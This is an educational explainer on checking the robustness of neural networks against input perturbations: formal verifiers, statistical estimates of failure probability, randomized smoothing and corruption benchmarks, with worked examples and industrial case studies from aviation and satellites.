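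1. x1 lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x2 lies between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε.
2. x1 + x2 is at least 1.5 − 2ε, and so is h1.
3. x1 − x2 is at most 0.5 + 2ε, and so is h2.
4. g = 2·h1 − h2 − 1 is at least 2 × (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) − 1 = 1.5 − 6ε.

This guaranteed margin is positive for every budget below 0.25, so the decision cannot change there. With a budget of 0.3, the calculation guarantees only that g is at least −0.3, which doesn't show whether the decision can change. The true worst margin at that budget is 0.3, so it cannot.

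The bound is too low because the lowest h1 requires x1 to be 0.7 and the highest h2 requires it to be 1.3, and no input can meet both conditions. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants also guaranteed a radius of 0.25, which is too small for the same reason.

### Splitting into cases

The verifier can complete the proof by considering two cases. With a budget of 0.3, x1 + x2 is at least 0.9, so h1 always equals x1 + x2. Only the sign of x1 − x2 is uncertain.

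- If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and g = x1 + 3·x2 − 1. Since x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 at least 0.2, g is at least 0.3.
- If x1 is smaller than x2, then h2 = 0 and g = 2·(x1 + x2) − 1. Since x1 + x2 is at least 0.9, g is at least 0.8.

Every input in the ball belongs to one of these cases and g is positive in both, so no perturbation of up to 0.3 changes the decision. For another budget ε, the two lower bounds on g are 1.5 − 4ε and 2 − 4ε. The split therefore proves that the decision stays the same for every budget below 0.375, which is the true radius.

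### Linear relaxation

A verifier can also get a better bound than interval propagation without splitting. Let z = x1 − x2, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1 when the budget is 0.3. ReLU(z) is zero up to z = 0 and then rises to 1.1. Over this range, it never exceeds the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ (11/12)·(z + 0.1).

If we replace h2 by this line, the lower bound for g is still a formula in x1 and x2:

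g ≥ (13/12)·x1 + (35/12)·x2 − 1.092.

The formula is lowest at (0.7, 0.2), where it equals 0.25. This is slightly below the true value of 0.3, but it is still positive, which proves that the decision holds. The result is better than with intervals because the calculation uses the same x1 and x2 throughout. Verifiers such as CROWN apply linear relaxation layer by layer to much larger networks.

| Method | Guaranteed margin at ε = 0.3 | Budgets proved |
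|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.3 | below 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.25 | below 0.35 |
| Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0.3 | below 0.375 |

Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier first calculates a relaxed bound for the whole perturbation set. If this bound is inconclusive, it picks a hidden unit whose input could be positive or negative, splits the set into those two cases and calculates a bound for each. It drops the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the others. Good relaxations let the verifier drop cases early.

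### Exact solvers and their cost

Engineers can also hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe h2 with a budget of 0.3, the engineer adds a variable a that can be only 0 or 1, together with four conditions:

- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≥ z
- h2 ≤ 1.1·a
- h2 ≤ z + 0.1·(1 − a)

If a = 1, these conditions force h2 to equal z. If a = 0, they force h2 to be zero and z to be no greater than zero. The conditions therefore describe ReLU exactly, so a solver that minimises g finds the true worst margin of 0.3. If the engineer lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions reduce to the straight line used in the relaxation above. MILP solvers use this easier version to get bounds while searching through the whole-number values.

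Marabou, mentioned earlier, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a tool that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. The engineer specifies the perturbation set and the property, and Marabou searches the set for an input that violates the property. Any such input is a counterexample. If Marabou proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the set.

These solvers can check properties that have little to do with a norm ball. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou confirmed that the network always turns its aircraft away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the analysis also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

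A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time and memory. Interval propagation and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, while branch and bound, MILP and SMT can be both sound and complete. These guarantees assume that the network's arithmetic is exact, so they may not hold exactly on a real computer, which rounds numbers.

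Complete verification can take a lot of computation. Checking a ReLU network's robustness around one input is NP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If 20 hidden units could each be on or off within the perturbation set, there may be 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Most problems need far fewer, because many units don't switch on or off within a small ball and good bounds eliminate whole groups of cases.

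Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran 107,495 queries with a complete verifier on 12 small networks trained on MNIST digits, with a limit of one hour per query. The verifier failed on 9% of the queries, running out of time on 3,432 and out of memory on 6,205.

Developers compare their verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. According to Bosman and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2023. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and can run on graphics processors. They add that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of weights. For networks too large for these verifiers, randomized smoothing can provide a statistical guarantee for a modified version of the classifier.

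In 2023, Cofer argued that neural networks could already be acceptable in highly critical aviation functions if they had a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a stated range. He did not expect large vision networks to meet the same requirements yet.

### The radius across a data set

Robust accuracy at a single budget can hide large differences between networks. Bosman and colleagues therefore estimate the radius of each image, which they call the critical ε, and study the distribution of these radii. A plot of the share of images whose radius exceeds each ε shows the robust accuracy at every budget, provided that images misclassified without any perturbation are left out, as they are here.

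Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.012, one of the 12 MNIST networks had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and another had 93%. When the budget rose to 0.04, the first network's robust accuracy fell to 49% and the second's to 66%. A buyer who compared them only at 0.012 would choose the network that is less robust at 0.04.

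Bosman and colleagues used a form of binary search to find each radius. Suppose the example network's decision is known to be safe at 0.2 and can change at 0.4. A proof that it is safe at 0.3 narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.4, and a proof at 0.35 narrows it to between 0.35 and 0.4. Each answer halves the range, but a query that runs out of time gives no answer, so they ran several queries in parallel. A proof for a large budget also covers every smaller one, so they could then stop any queries for smaller budgets still running.

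Running two queries in parallel instead of one at a time cut the average search time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, but used about 25% more processor time. Eight parallel queries reduced the average to 1.2 hours and used more than twice as much processor time as two.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, most images have a fairly small radius and a few have a much larger one. The radii did not differ significantly between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that engineers could therefore predict the radii of new images from a small sample, without running a verifier on each one.

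The samples are too small to support this firmly. Each contained at most 100 images, and with two samples of that size, a difference is significant only if the two curves are at least 19 percentage points apart at some budget. Robust accuracy could be 80% on the training images and 65% on the test images, and the difference would not be significant. An engineer who has to meet a safety requirement should measure the radii on test images. Most of the networks trained on adversarial examples did not follow the log-normal shape.

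A small radius depends partly on the image and partly on the network. When the researchers ranked images by radius, the rankings from two networks had an average correlation of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fragile images found with one network are therefore a useful start for testing another, but testing only those images will miss many of the second network's weak points.

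For larger networks and those trained to resist attacks, the upper and lower bounds were often far apart. The table shows some of the results on test images. A query "failed near the radius" if the verifier ran out of time or memory at a budget between the two bounds.

| Data and network | Training | Images where a query failed near the radius | Average gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | ordinary | 19% | 0.003 |
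| Digits, fully connected | with PGD examples | 31% | 0.003 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | with PGD examples | 85% | 0.029 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | ordinary | 85% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | with PGD examples | 100% | 0.048 |

A gap of 0.048 between the bounds is larger than the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, so an assessor often can't tell whether a network's radius meets that budget. Results were worse on CIFAR-10 photographs. For a fully connected network trained with PGD examples, the verifier answered no queries for 62% of the images.

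Training can also make a network easier to verify. DiffAI, a training method whose objective includes an approximation of the network's possible outputs, reduced the average gap for one convolutional digit network from 0.012 to 0.006. Training with PGD examples raised it to 0.037. A network with a larger proven radius than another may therefore be more robust or just easier to verify. Comparing the upper bounds as well can help show which explanation is right.

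### Stress in aircraft structures

Verification is more practical on the small networks that some engineering systems use. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies research prototypes of networks at Airbus that predict the stress in aircraft parts. The networks replace slow physical simulations, so that an airline could plan maintenance from each aircraft's flight history instead of assuming the same wear for a whole fleet.

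Each network takes 216 loads as input and predicts 81 stresses. It has two hidden layers of 165 units each. The perturbation set lets every load change by up to 5% of its own value. The permitted change in a predicted stress depends on its size, in the normalised units that the network uses:

- If the original prediction is between −10 and 10, it may move by at most 1.
- If the original prediction is outside this range, it may move by at most 5%.

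A test point passes only if all 81 outputs meet this requirement. Airbus previously checked stability by sampling perturbed inputs at random, which is slow with 216 inputs and can't prove that a point is stable.

The researchers applied three methods in sequence, each only to the points that the previous methods had not settled. They used PGD to search for violations, then CROWN to try to prove points stable, and finally a MILP-based verifier. The table gives the results for 1,000 test points and two versions of the network, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500.

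| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved stable by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved stable by the MILP-based verifier | 4 | 23 |
| Time for the combination | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for the MILP-based verifier alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The combination was 16 times faster for one network and about 3 times faster for the other. For the 500-epoch network, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds. Without PGD, the time for the 2-epoch network rose back to 267 seconds, because the MILP-based verifier then had to find the violations itself. Without CROWN, the time for the 500-epoch network rose from 320 to 580 seconds.

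PGD found every violation in this test, which Ducoffe and colleagues could know only because the other methods proved all the remaining points stable. They expect that more stable networks may need stronger searches. They also observe that longer training did not make the networks more stable overall, and suggest including stability in the training objective.

The requirement itself may explain part of the failure rate of about 45%. Suppose the true stress is 3 times one load minus 2 times another, and both loads are 20. The stress is then 20, so the requirement permits a change of 1. If one load rises by 5% and the other falls by 5%, the true stress changes by 5, or 25%, so even a network that reproduced the physics perfectly would fail.

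The limit also changes abruptly at 10. A predicted stress of 9.9 is allowed to change by 1, but a stress of 10.1 by only about 0.5, which helps explain why most violations occurred above 10. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that engineers should examine whether looser limits would be feasible. Engineers could also run the original simulation on some of the counterexamples to separate faults in the network from faults in the requirement.

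### The remaining life of bearings

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal verification could support the approval of neural networks in aviation. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the work, which the partners published in 2023. They tested a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect the control of an aircraft.

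*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the estimator as a convolutional network and expresses two of its requirements, stability and monotonicity, as formal properties. Monotonicity concerns the direction of the response, so an engineer might require, for example, that faster growth in the signs of wear never lengthen the estimated life. The estimator has also served as a benchmark at VNN-COMP, where developers can test their tools on an industrial problem.

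The requirements should hold for every valid input, but existing tools work best on small regions. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each global property with a set of local properties around the points in the test data. It uses abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval propagation, which can prove a property, and simulation to search for violations that would refute it. Some cases may remain unsettled.

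Replacing a global property with local ones leaves gaps between the test points. Kirov and colleagues say that future work should test whether the replacement is justified and bound the error it introduces. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* raises the same problem for verification around individual points in general, since nobody can list all future inputs, and adds that the regions around the points are often arbitrary. More test points help only if they cover the conditions in which the bearings will operate.

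EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle machine-learning applications more widely.

### Faults in satellite reaction wheels

A network may be only one part of a larger program, and a proof about the network does not automatically cover the rest. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* with the space fault detector mentioned earlier. The detector monitors reaction wheels, the motor-driven disks that turn a satellite, for four types of anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

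The program receives a series of measurements of a wheel's speed and friction. It divides the series into intervals of roughly constant friction and summarises the changes between them in histograms. Two neural networks then use these histograms to detect anomalies C and D. Each network has one hidden layer of only 10 units, so Marabou can settle every query about it. But the researchers could not formally verify the ordinary Python code that computes the histograms.

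They used sampling to get around this. For each series of measurements, the method has three steps:

1. Perturb the series ten times and calculate the histogram for each version.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of every histogram bar, which together form an envelope.
3. Use Marabou to check whether the network gives every histogram in the envelope the original class.

Marabou's answer is exact for the envelope, but the envelope only estimates what the perturbation can do. Some perturbed series may produce histograms outside it. With random noise, the chance that an eleventh version falls outside the range of the first ten is about 18% for any one bar, if no two values are the same. It may fall outside by only a small amount, since Longuet and colleagues found that the envelope changed little after ten versions. The envelope may also contain histograms that no perturbed series could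 produce, so a counterexample from Marabou isn't necessarily a real failure. To confirm one, a tester would have to find a perturbed series that leads to a wrong classification.

The researchers worked with experts on the system to choose perturbations that suit a series of measurements better than a norm ball would. They used three kinds of random noise, a slowly growing sensor error, a change of scale and missing data. They applied these only to series that the program had classified correctly.

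The networks withstood uniform noise much better than Poisson noise of comparable strength. Removing up to 50% of the measurements made little difference for most classes, but changing the scale of a series by more than 2% often changed the predicted class. Many of these changes affected only the urgency level, and the networks were fairly robust to rescaling when the researchers asked only whether an anomaly was present. When rescaling affected detection, the networks were more likely to miss a real anomaly than to raise a false alarm. Missing an anomaly is the more serious error for a satellite that nobody can repair.

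Longuet and colleagues also looked for conditions that would guarantee the class of any histogram that met them, not just those near a known example. For the lowest urgency level of anomaly C, they required every bar to stay within a stated range and the sum of each bar's value times its position to lie between 1.32 and 1.83. They used Marabou to prove that the network gives every histogram that meets these conditions the same class. The conditions excluded 11% of the known histograms for that class, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

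This guarantee also applies to a perturbed series, however large the perturbation, as long as the series' histogram still meets the conditions. The program can check these conditions while the satellite is operating, whatever caused the perturbation. The researchers found similar conditions for the highest urgency level of anomaly C and for the absence of that anomaly, but not for the middle level or for any class of anomaly D.

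## How often a random perturbation causes a failure

At (1, 0.5), the example network keeps its decision under every L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.375. With a budget of 0.5, both readings can fall by 0.5, which gives the input (0.5, 0) and a margin of −0.5. If the sensor errors are random, an engineer also needs to know how likely they are to change the decision.

### Violation probability

The violation probability is the chance that a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution breaks the required property. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed it as a measure for networks that have some counterexamples. If the property is an unchanged decision, the violation probability at an input x that the example network classifies as A is

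P(g(x + δ) ≤ 0), with δ drawn from the stated distribution.

Recent papers often report the complement, 1 minus this probability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness in this way.

Suppose the two readings have independent errors, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The perturbed inputs then fill a square of area 1. The decision changes where x1 + 3·x2 is less than 1, which inside the square is a right-angled triangle with short sides 1/2 and 1/6. Its area is 1/24, so about 4% of random perturbations change the decision. A tester who tries 20 of them has a 43% chance of seeing no failure, since (23/24)²⁰ = 0.43.

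The worst case and the probability respond differently to the budget:

| L∞ budget | Worst margin | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.38 | −0.02 | about 1 in 8,700 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 in 384 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 in 24 |

The gap between the worst perturbation and a typical random one is far larger when a network has many inputs. In the earlier weighted sum of 784 pixels, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can lower the sum by up to 7.84. If the margin is 1.5, that is more than five times the fall needed to cause a failure, but independent, uniformly distributed changes lower the sum by 1.5 with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁸. A tester who relies on random noise will almost certainly miss the failure, which the fast gradient sign method finds in one step.

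### Splitting a rare event into common ones

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to run the network on many random perturbations and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but rarer failures require more runs. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs.

Multilevel splitting replaces the rare event with a series of more common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, and notes that researchers have used it to estimate how often self-driving policies fail. With a budget of 0.4, the example network's margin has to pass through 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 before it reaches zero:

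| Event | Probability | Share of the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at most 0.7 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Margin at most 0.3 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| Margin at most 0.1 | 1/96 | 1/4 |
| Margin at most 0 | 1/384 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the shares in the last column gives 1/384. Each share is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample. With 1,000 independent samples at each of the four levels, the typical error of the product is about 12%, compared with 31% for 4,000 direct samples.

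The difficulty is getting samples at the lower levels, because an engineer can't simply draw perturbations that already have a margin below 0.1. Webb and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the stated distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the inputs, such as 10%, have a margin at or below it. If this level would be below zero, use zero.
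3. Record the share of inputs that reached the level and discard the others.
4. Copy the remaining inputs at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin back above the level. The acceptance rule also keeps the samples consistent with the original distribution.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

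With a share of 10%, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about nine levels. If no perturbation can cause a failure, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure also stops if the running product falls below a chosen minimum. It then returns an estimate of zero.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network had counterexamples and the other 328 did not. Multilevel splitting with 10,000 samples per level classified all 500 correctly. Direct sampling missed the counterexamples to eight properties, even with 10 billion samples per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

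The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks too large for formal verification. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, its estimates agreed with those from direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. But inputs with more values need more random steps at each level. The theory also assumes that the margin varies continuously. If a preprocessing step rounds the readings, as in the example where CLEVER failed, many samples have exactly the same margin, so this assumption fails.

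Any failing input the method finds is a genuine counterexample. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are no failures, because they may be too rare for the method to detect or the samples may have missed them.

### Testing against a critical probability

An assessor may need to know only whether the violation probability is below some limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) treats this as a statistical test. The user chooses a critical probability, such as 10⁻³⁰, and a significance level α, such as 0.01. If the true violation probability is above the critical one, the test should have at most an α probability of accepting the network.

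The test keeps very few samples, often just two. In each iteration it removes the sample with the largest margin and replaces it with a copy of a remaining sample. It then mixes fresh noise into the copy several times, keeping each change only if the margin stays below that of the removed sample. The test rejects the network if all the samples become failures, and accepts it if this hasn't happened after a set number of iterations.

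With N samples, each iteration multiplies the probability of the region containing the samples by about e^(−1/N), so two samples need about 138 iterations to reach 10⁻³⁰. Chance may make them progress faster or slower, so Tit and colleagues set the limit at 167 iterations for an α of 0.01. If each replacement takes 40 runs of the network, the whole test takes at most about 6,700 runs, while direct sampling would need more than 10³⁰.

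α accounts only for error from random sampling, not for an unrealistic choice of noise. It is exact only if each replacement sample is independent of the others. The replacements get closer to independent as the number of mixing steps grows, but the experiments used only 20 or 40.

Tit and colleagues compared their test with a complete verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They checked five properties of each network, or 225 cases, with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test accepted all 107 cases that the verifier had proved and nine that it had rejected. The test gave the same answers in each of ten runs.

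They attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was still too high. That explanation would require extraordinarily small failure regions. The networks have five inputs, so a cube with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under uniform noise would span only a ten-billionth of each input's range. Alternatively, two samples may have got stuck in one part of the input space and never reached a larger failure region elsewhere. Running the test with more samples would help show which explanation is right.

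They compared the test with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, on MNIST digits. The table shows the share of images each accepted, with a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵.

| L∞ budget | Proved by DeepPoly | Accepted by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The test never rejects an image that has no counterexamples, so its acceptance rate is an upper bound on the share of images that are robust. At a budget of 0.1, this share is between 22% and 85%. The test also scales to much larger networks, such as the standard image classifier ResNet50, for which it took about 34 seconds and 1,500 runs per ImageNet photograph at a budget of 0.02. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, it accepted 81% of the photographs, but a gradient search might still find counterexamples for any of them.

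ISO's draft of Part 3 lists both of these methods under statistical reliability engineering and describes them as "not sound". It also lists two measures of a network's uncertainty there. One is the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the output varies when random units are switched off. Neither directly measures the effect of an input perturbation, and a network can be confident about both an image and an adversarial version that it misclassifies.

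### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can also provide a guarantee against the worst perturbation, but only for a modified classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any base network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and returns the class that the base network is most likely to give.

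Let pA be the probability of the most likely class under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's decision cannot change under any L2 perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With two classes, the formula reduces to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

For two classes, Cohen and colleagues base their proof on the least robust base network with a given pA. As the input moves in some direction, class A loses probability fastest if all of class B lies ahead, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. This boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from the original input for A to start with probability pA. Until the input reaches the boundary, more than half of its noisy copies fall on A's side. Every other base network with the same pA is at least as robust.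 Cohen and colleagues also prove that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

For the example network at (1, 0.5), noise with σ = 0.2 gives class A a probability of 0.991. The radius is therefore 0.2 × 2.37 = 0.474, which is also the original network's L2 distance to the decision boundary. The two agree because nearly all the noisy copies fall either where the network is linear or far from its boundary.

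The original network and the smoothed classifier can classify the same input differently. Suppose the example network also assigned class B to a disc of radius 0.01 centred 0.05 away from (1, 0.5). A perturbation slightly larger than 0.04 could then change the original network's decision. But only about 0.1% of the noisy copies would land in the disc, so the smoothed classifier's guaranteed radius would fall only from 0.474 to 0.465. This radius provides no guarantee for an engineer who deploys the original network.

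For a real network, nobody can calculate pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for pA from the count.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, use it to calculate the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

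The permitted error rate α is 0.001, so for any one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong class or too large a radius. A correct guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, so the 0.1% is not the share of perturbations that may succeed. The error rate applies to each image separately, so 10,000 images could produce up to 10 false guarantees on average.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same class, the lower bound for pA is 0.99993, so the radius is 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. More noise gives larger radii, but it makes the images harder to classify. The table shows the best result at each radius for smoothed ImageNet classifiers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the listed radius.

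| Noise σ | Accuracy without perturbations | L2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs, but the radii are small for images with 150,528 values. An L2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only a third of an 8-bit step. To cover a whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, an L2 ball would need a radius of about 12.2, as calculated earlier.

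Using the smoothed classifier also takes more computation, because every decision needs many runs. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues could classify an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker may be able to exploit this, because a perturbation just inside the guaranteed radius can bring the two leading classes so close together that the classifier usually gives no answer. The guarantee covers only the ideal smoothed decision, which the sampled version can fail to reach.

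### Performance drop and corruption benchmarks

Developers often want one figure for a whole test set instead of a probability for each image. The simplest is the performance drop, the score on unperturbed data minus the score on perturbed data. If accuracy falls from 90% to 82% in fog, the drop is 8 percentage points.

Many decisions can change even when the drop is small. Fog might make the network misclassify 12% of the images it used to get right while correcting 4% that it used to get wrong. The constant classifier from the earlier section has no drop, so a report should give both scores as well as their difference.

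For networks that predict a quantity, the score is usually an error, such as the mean squared error. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on this error for a given perturbation of the inputs. They treat the network as a black box and introduce robustness curves for comparisons within and between data sets.

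For image classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so they compare each network with AlexNet on the same corruption:

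corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five levels).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over all 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much the networks deteriorate. Suppose a classifier's error is 20% on clean images and averages 44% in fog. AlexNet's error is 43.5% on clean images, and suppose it averages 70% in fog. The classifier's corruption error for fog is 44/70, or 63%, but its relative corruption error is (44 − 20)/(70 − 43.5), or 91%.

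mCE and relative mCE can lead to opposite conclusions. In 2019, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, clearly better than AlexNet's 100%, but a relative mCE of 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better designs had improved accuracy without making networks much more robust apart from that. But the relative measure is a little unfair to accurate networks. AlexNet already misclassified 43.5% of the clean photographs, so it had fewer correct classifications that could become errors. Other results suggest that design did affect robustness. DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE than ResNet-50, 73.4%, despite a slightly higher clean error, 25.6% against 23.9%.

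A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's label changes under small perturbations. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which a photograph might slowly rotate or grow brighter. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs that get different labels. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the original photograph instead. Dividing the flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate. When photographs gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 gave different labels to 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs.

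Corruption error and flip rate don't always improve together. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, made one classifier more accurate on corrupted images but less stable from frame to frame. Engineers testing a video system should therefore measure both.

An average over corruptions also depends on which ones it includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) examines whether networks that withstand one corruption also tend to withstand another. If they do, a benchmark that contains both may count nearly the same ability twice. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise, and ResNet-50's corruption errors on them are 80%, 82% and 83%. These three make up a fifth of the overall score, so a network can improve its score by improving only on noise.

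### Are the old corruptions still new?

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended ImageNet-C to test networks on corruptions absent from their training data, and discouraged training on those corruptions. This was easy when networks learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many later networks learned from huge collections of web images, which include blur, noise and compression errors. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good ImageNet-C score no longer shows whether such a network can handle corruptions it has not seen.

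LAION-C is a replacement for ImageNet-C that uses six artificial distortions unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Researchers tested 58 vision models on 16 broad classes, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. The models' scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C.

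Lower scores on LAION-C don't alone show that its distortions are new, because the distortions may just be harder. Li and colleagues deliberately set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. Their other evidence is that they easily found web images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions, and that LAION-C was farther from the web images than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections.

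Their clearest evidence that exposure matters comes from retraining one model on images with the six distortions:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

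The average performance drop fell from 43 percentage points to 12. A developer who saw only the second result might think the model handles unfamiliar images well, not knowing it had been trained on these distortions.

Exposure can't explain all the progress since 2019. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best person on most of the distortions, even though the models had probably never been trained on them. The models and people made different mistakes, which suggests that they relied on different parts of the images.

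Whether exposure during training is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If a car will be driven in fog, the engineer wants a network that learned to handle fog in training, and a fog test is still useful. The fog test's score is poor evidence of how the network would handle a fault that nobody anticipated. LAION-C is better for testing that, but its distortions don't occur in ordinary use, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail there.

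### Worst case or probability

Most robustness research concerns the worst case, according to the 2025 guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. Supporters of probabilistic measures argue that this is often the wrong standard. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one without any counterexamples, so every candidate will fail a worst-case test. The manufacturer still has to decide whether one of them is safe enough, and needs to know how often each one fails.

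This argument doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose their perturbations. The 784-pixel sum above fails under random noise less than once in 10¹⁸ tries, but an attacker who knows its weights succeeds at the first attempt. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary. But judging a defence only by the worst case can hide a real benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already defeated with stronger attacks, and found that it reduced the flip probability under common perturbations by 41% on a set of small images.

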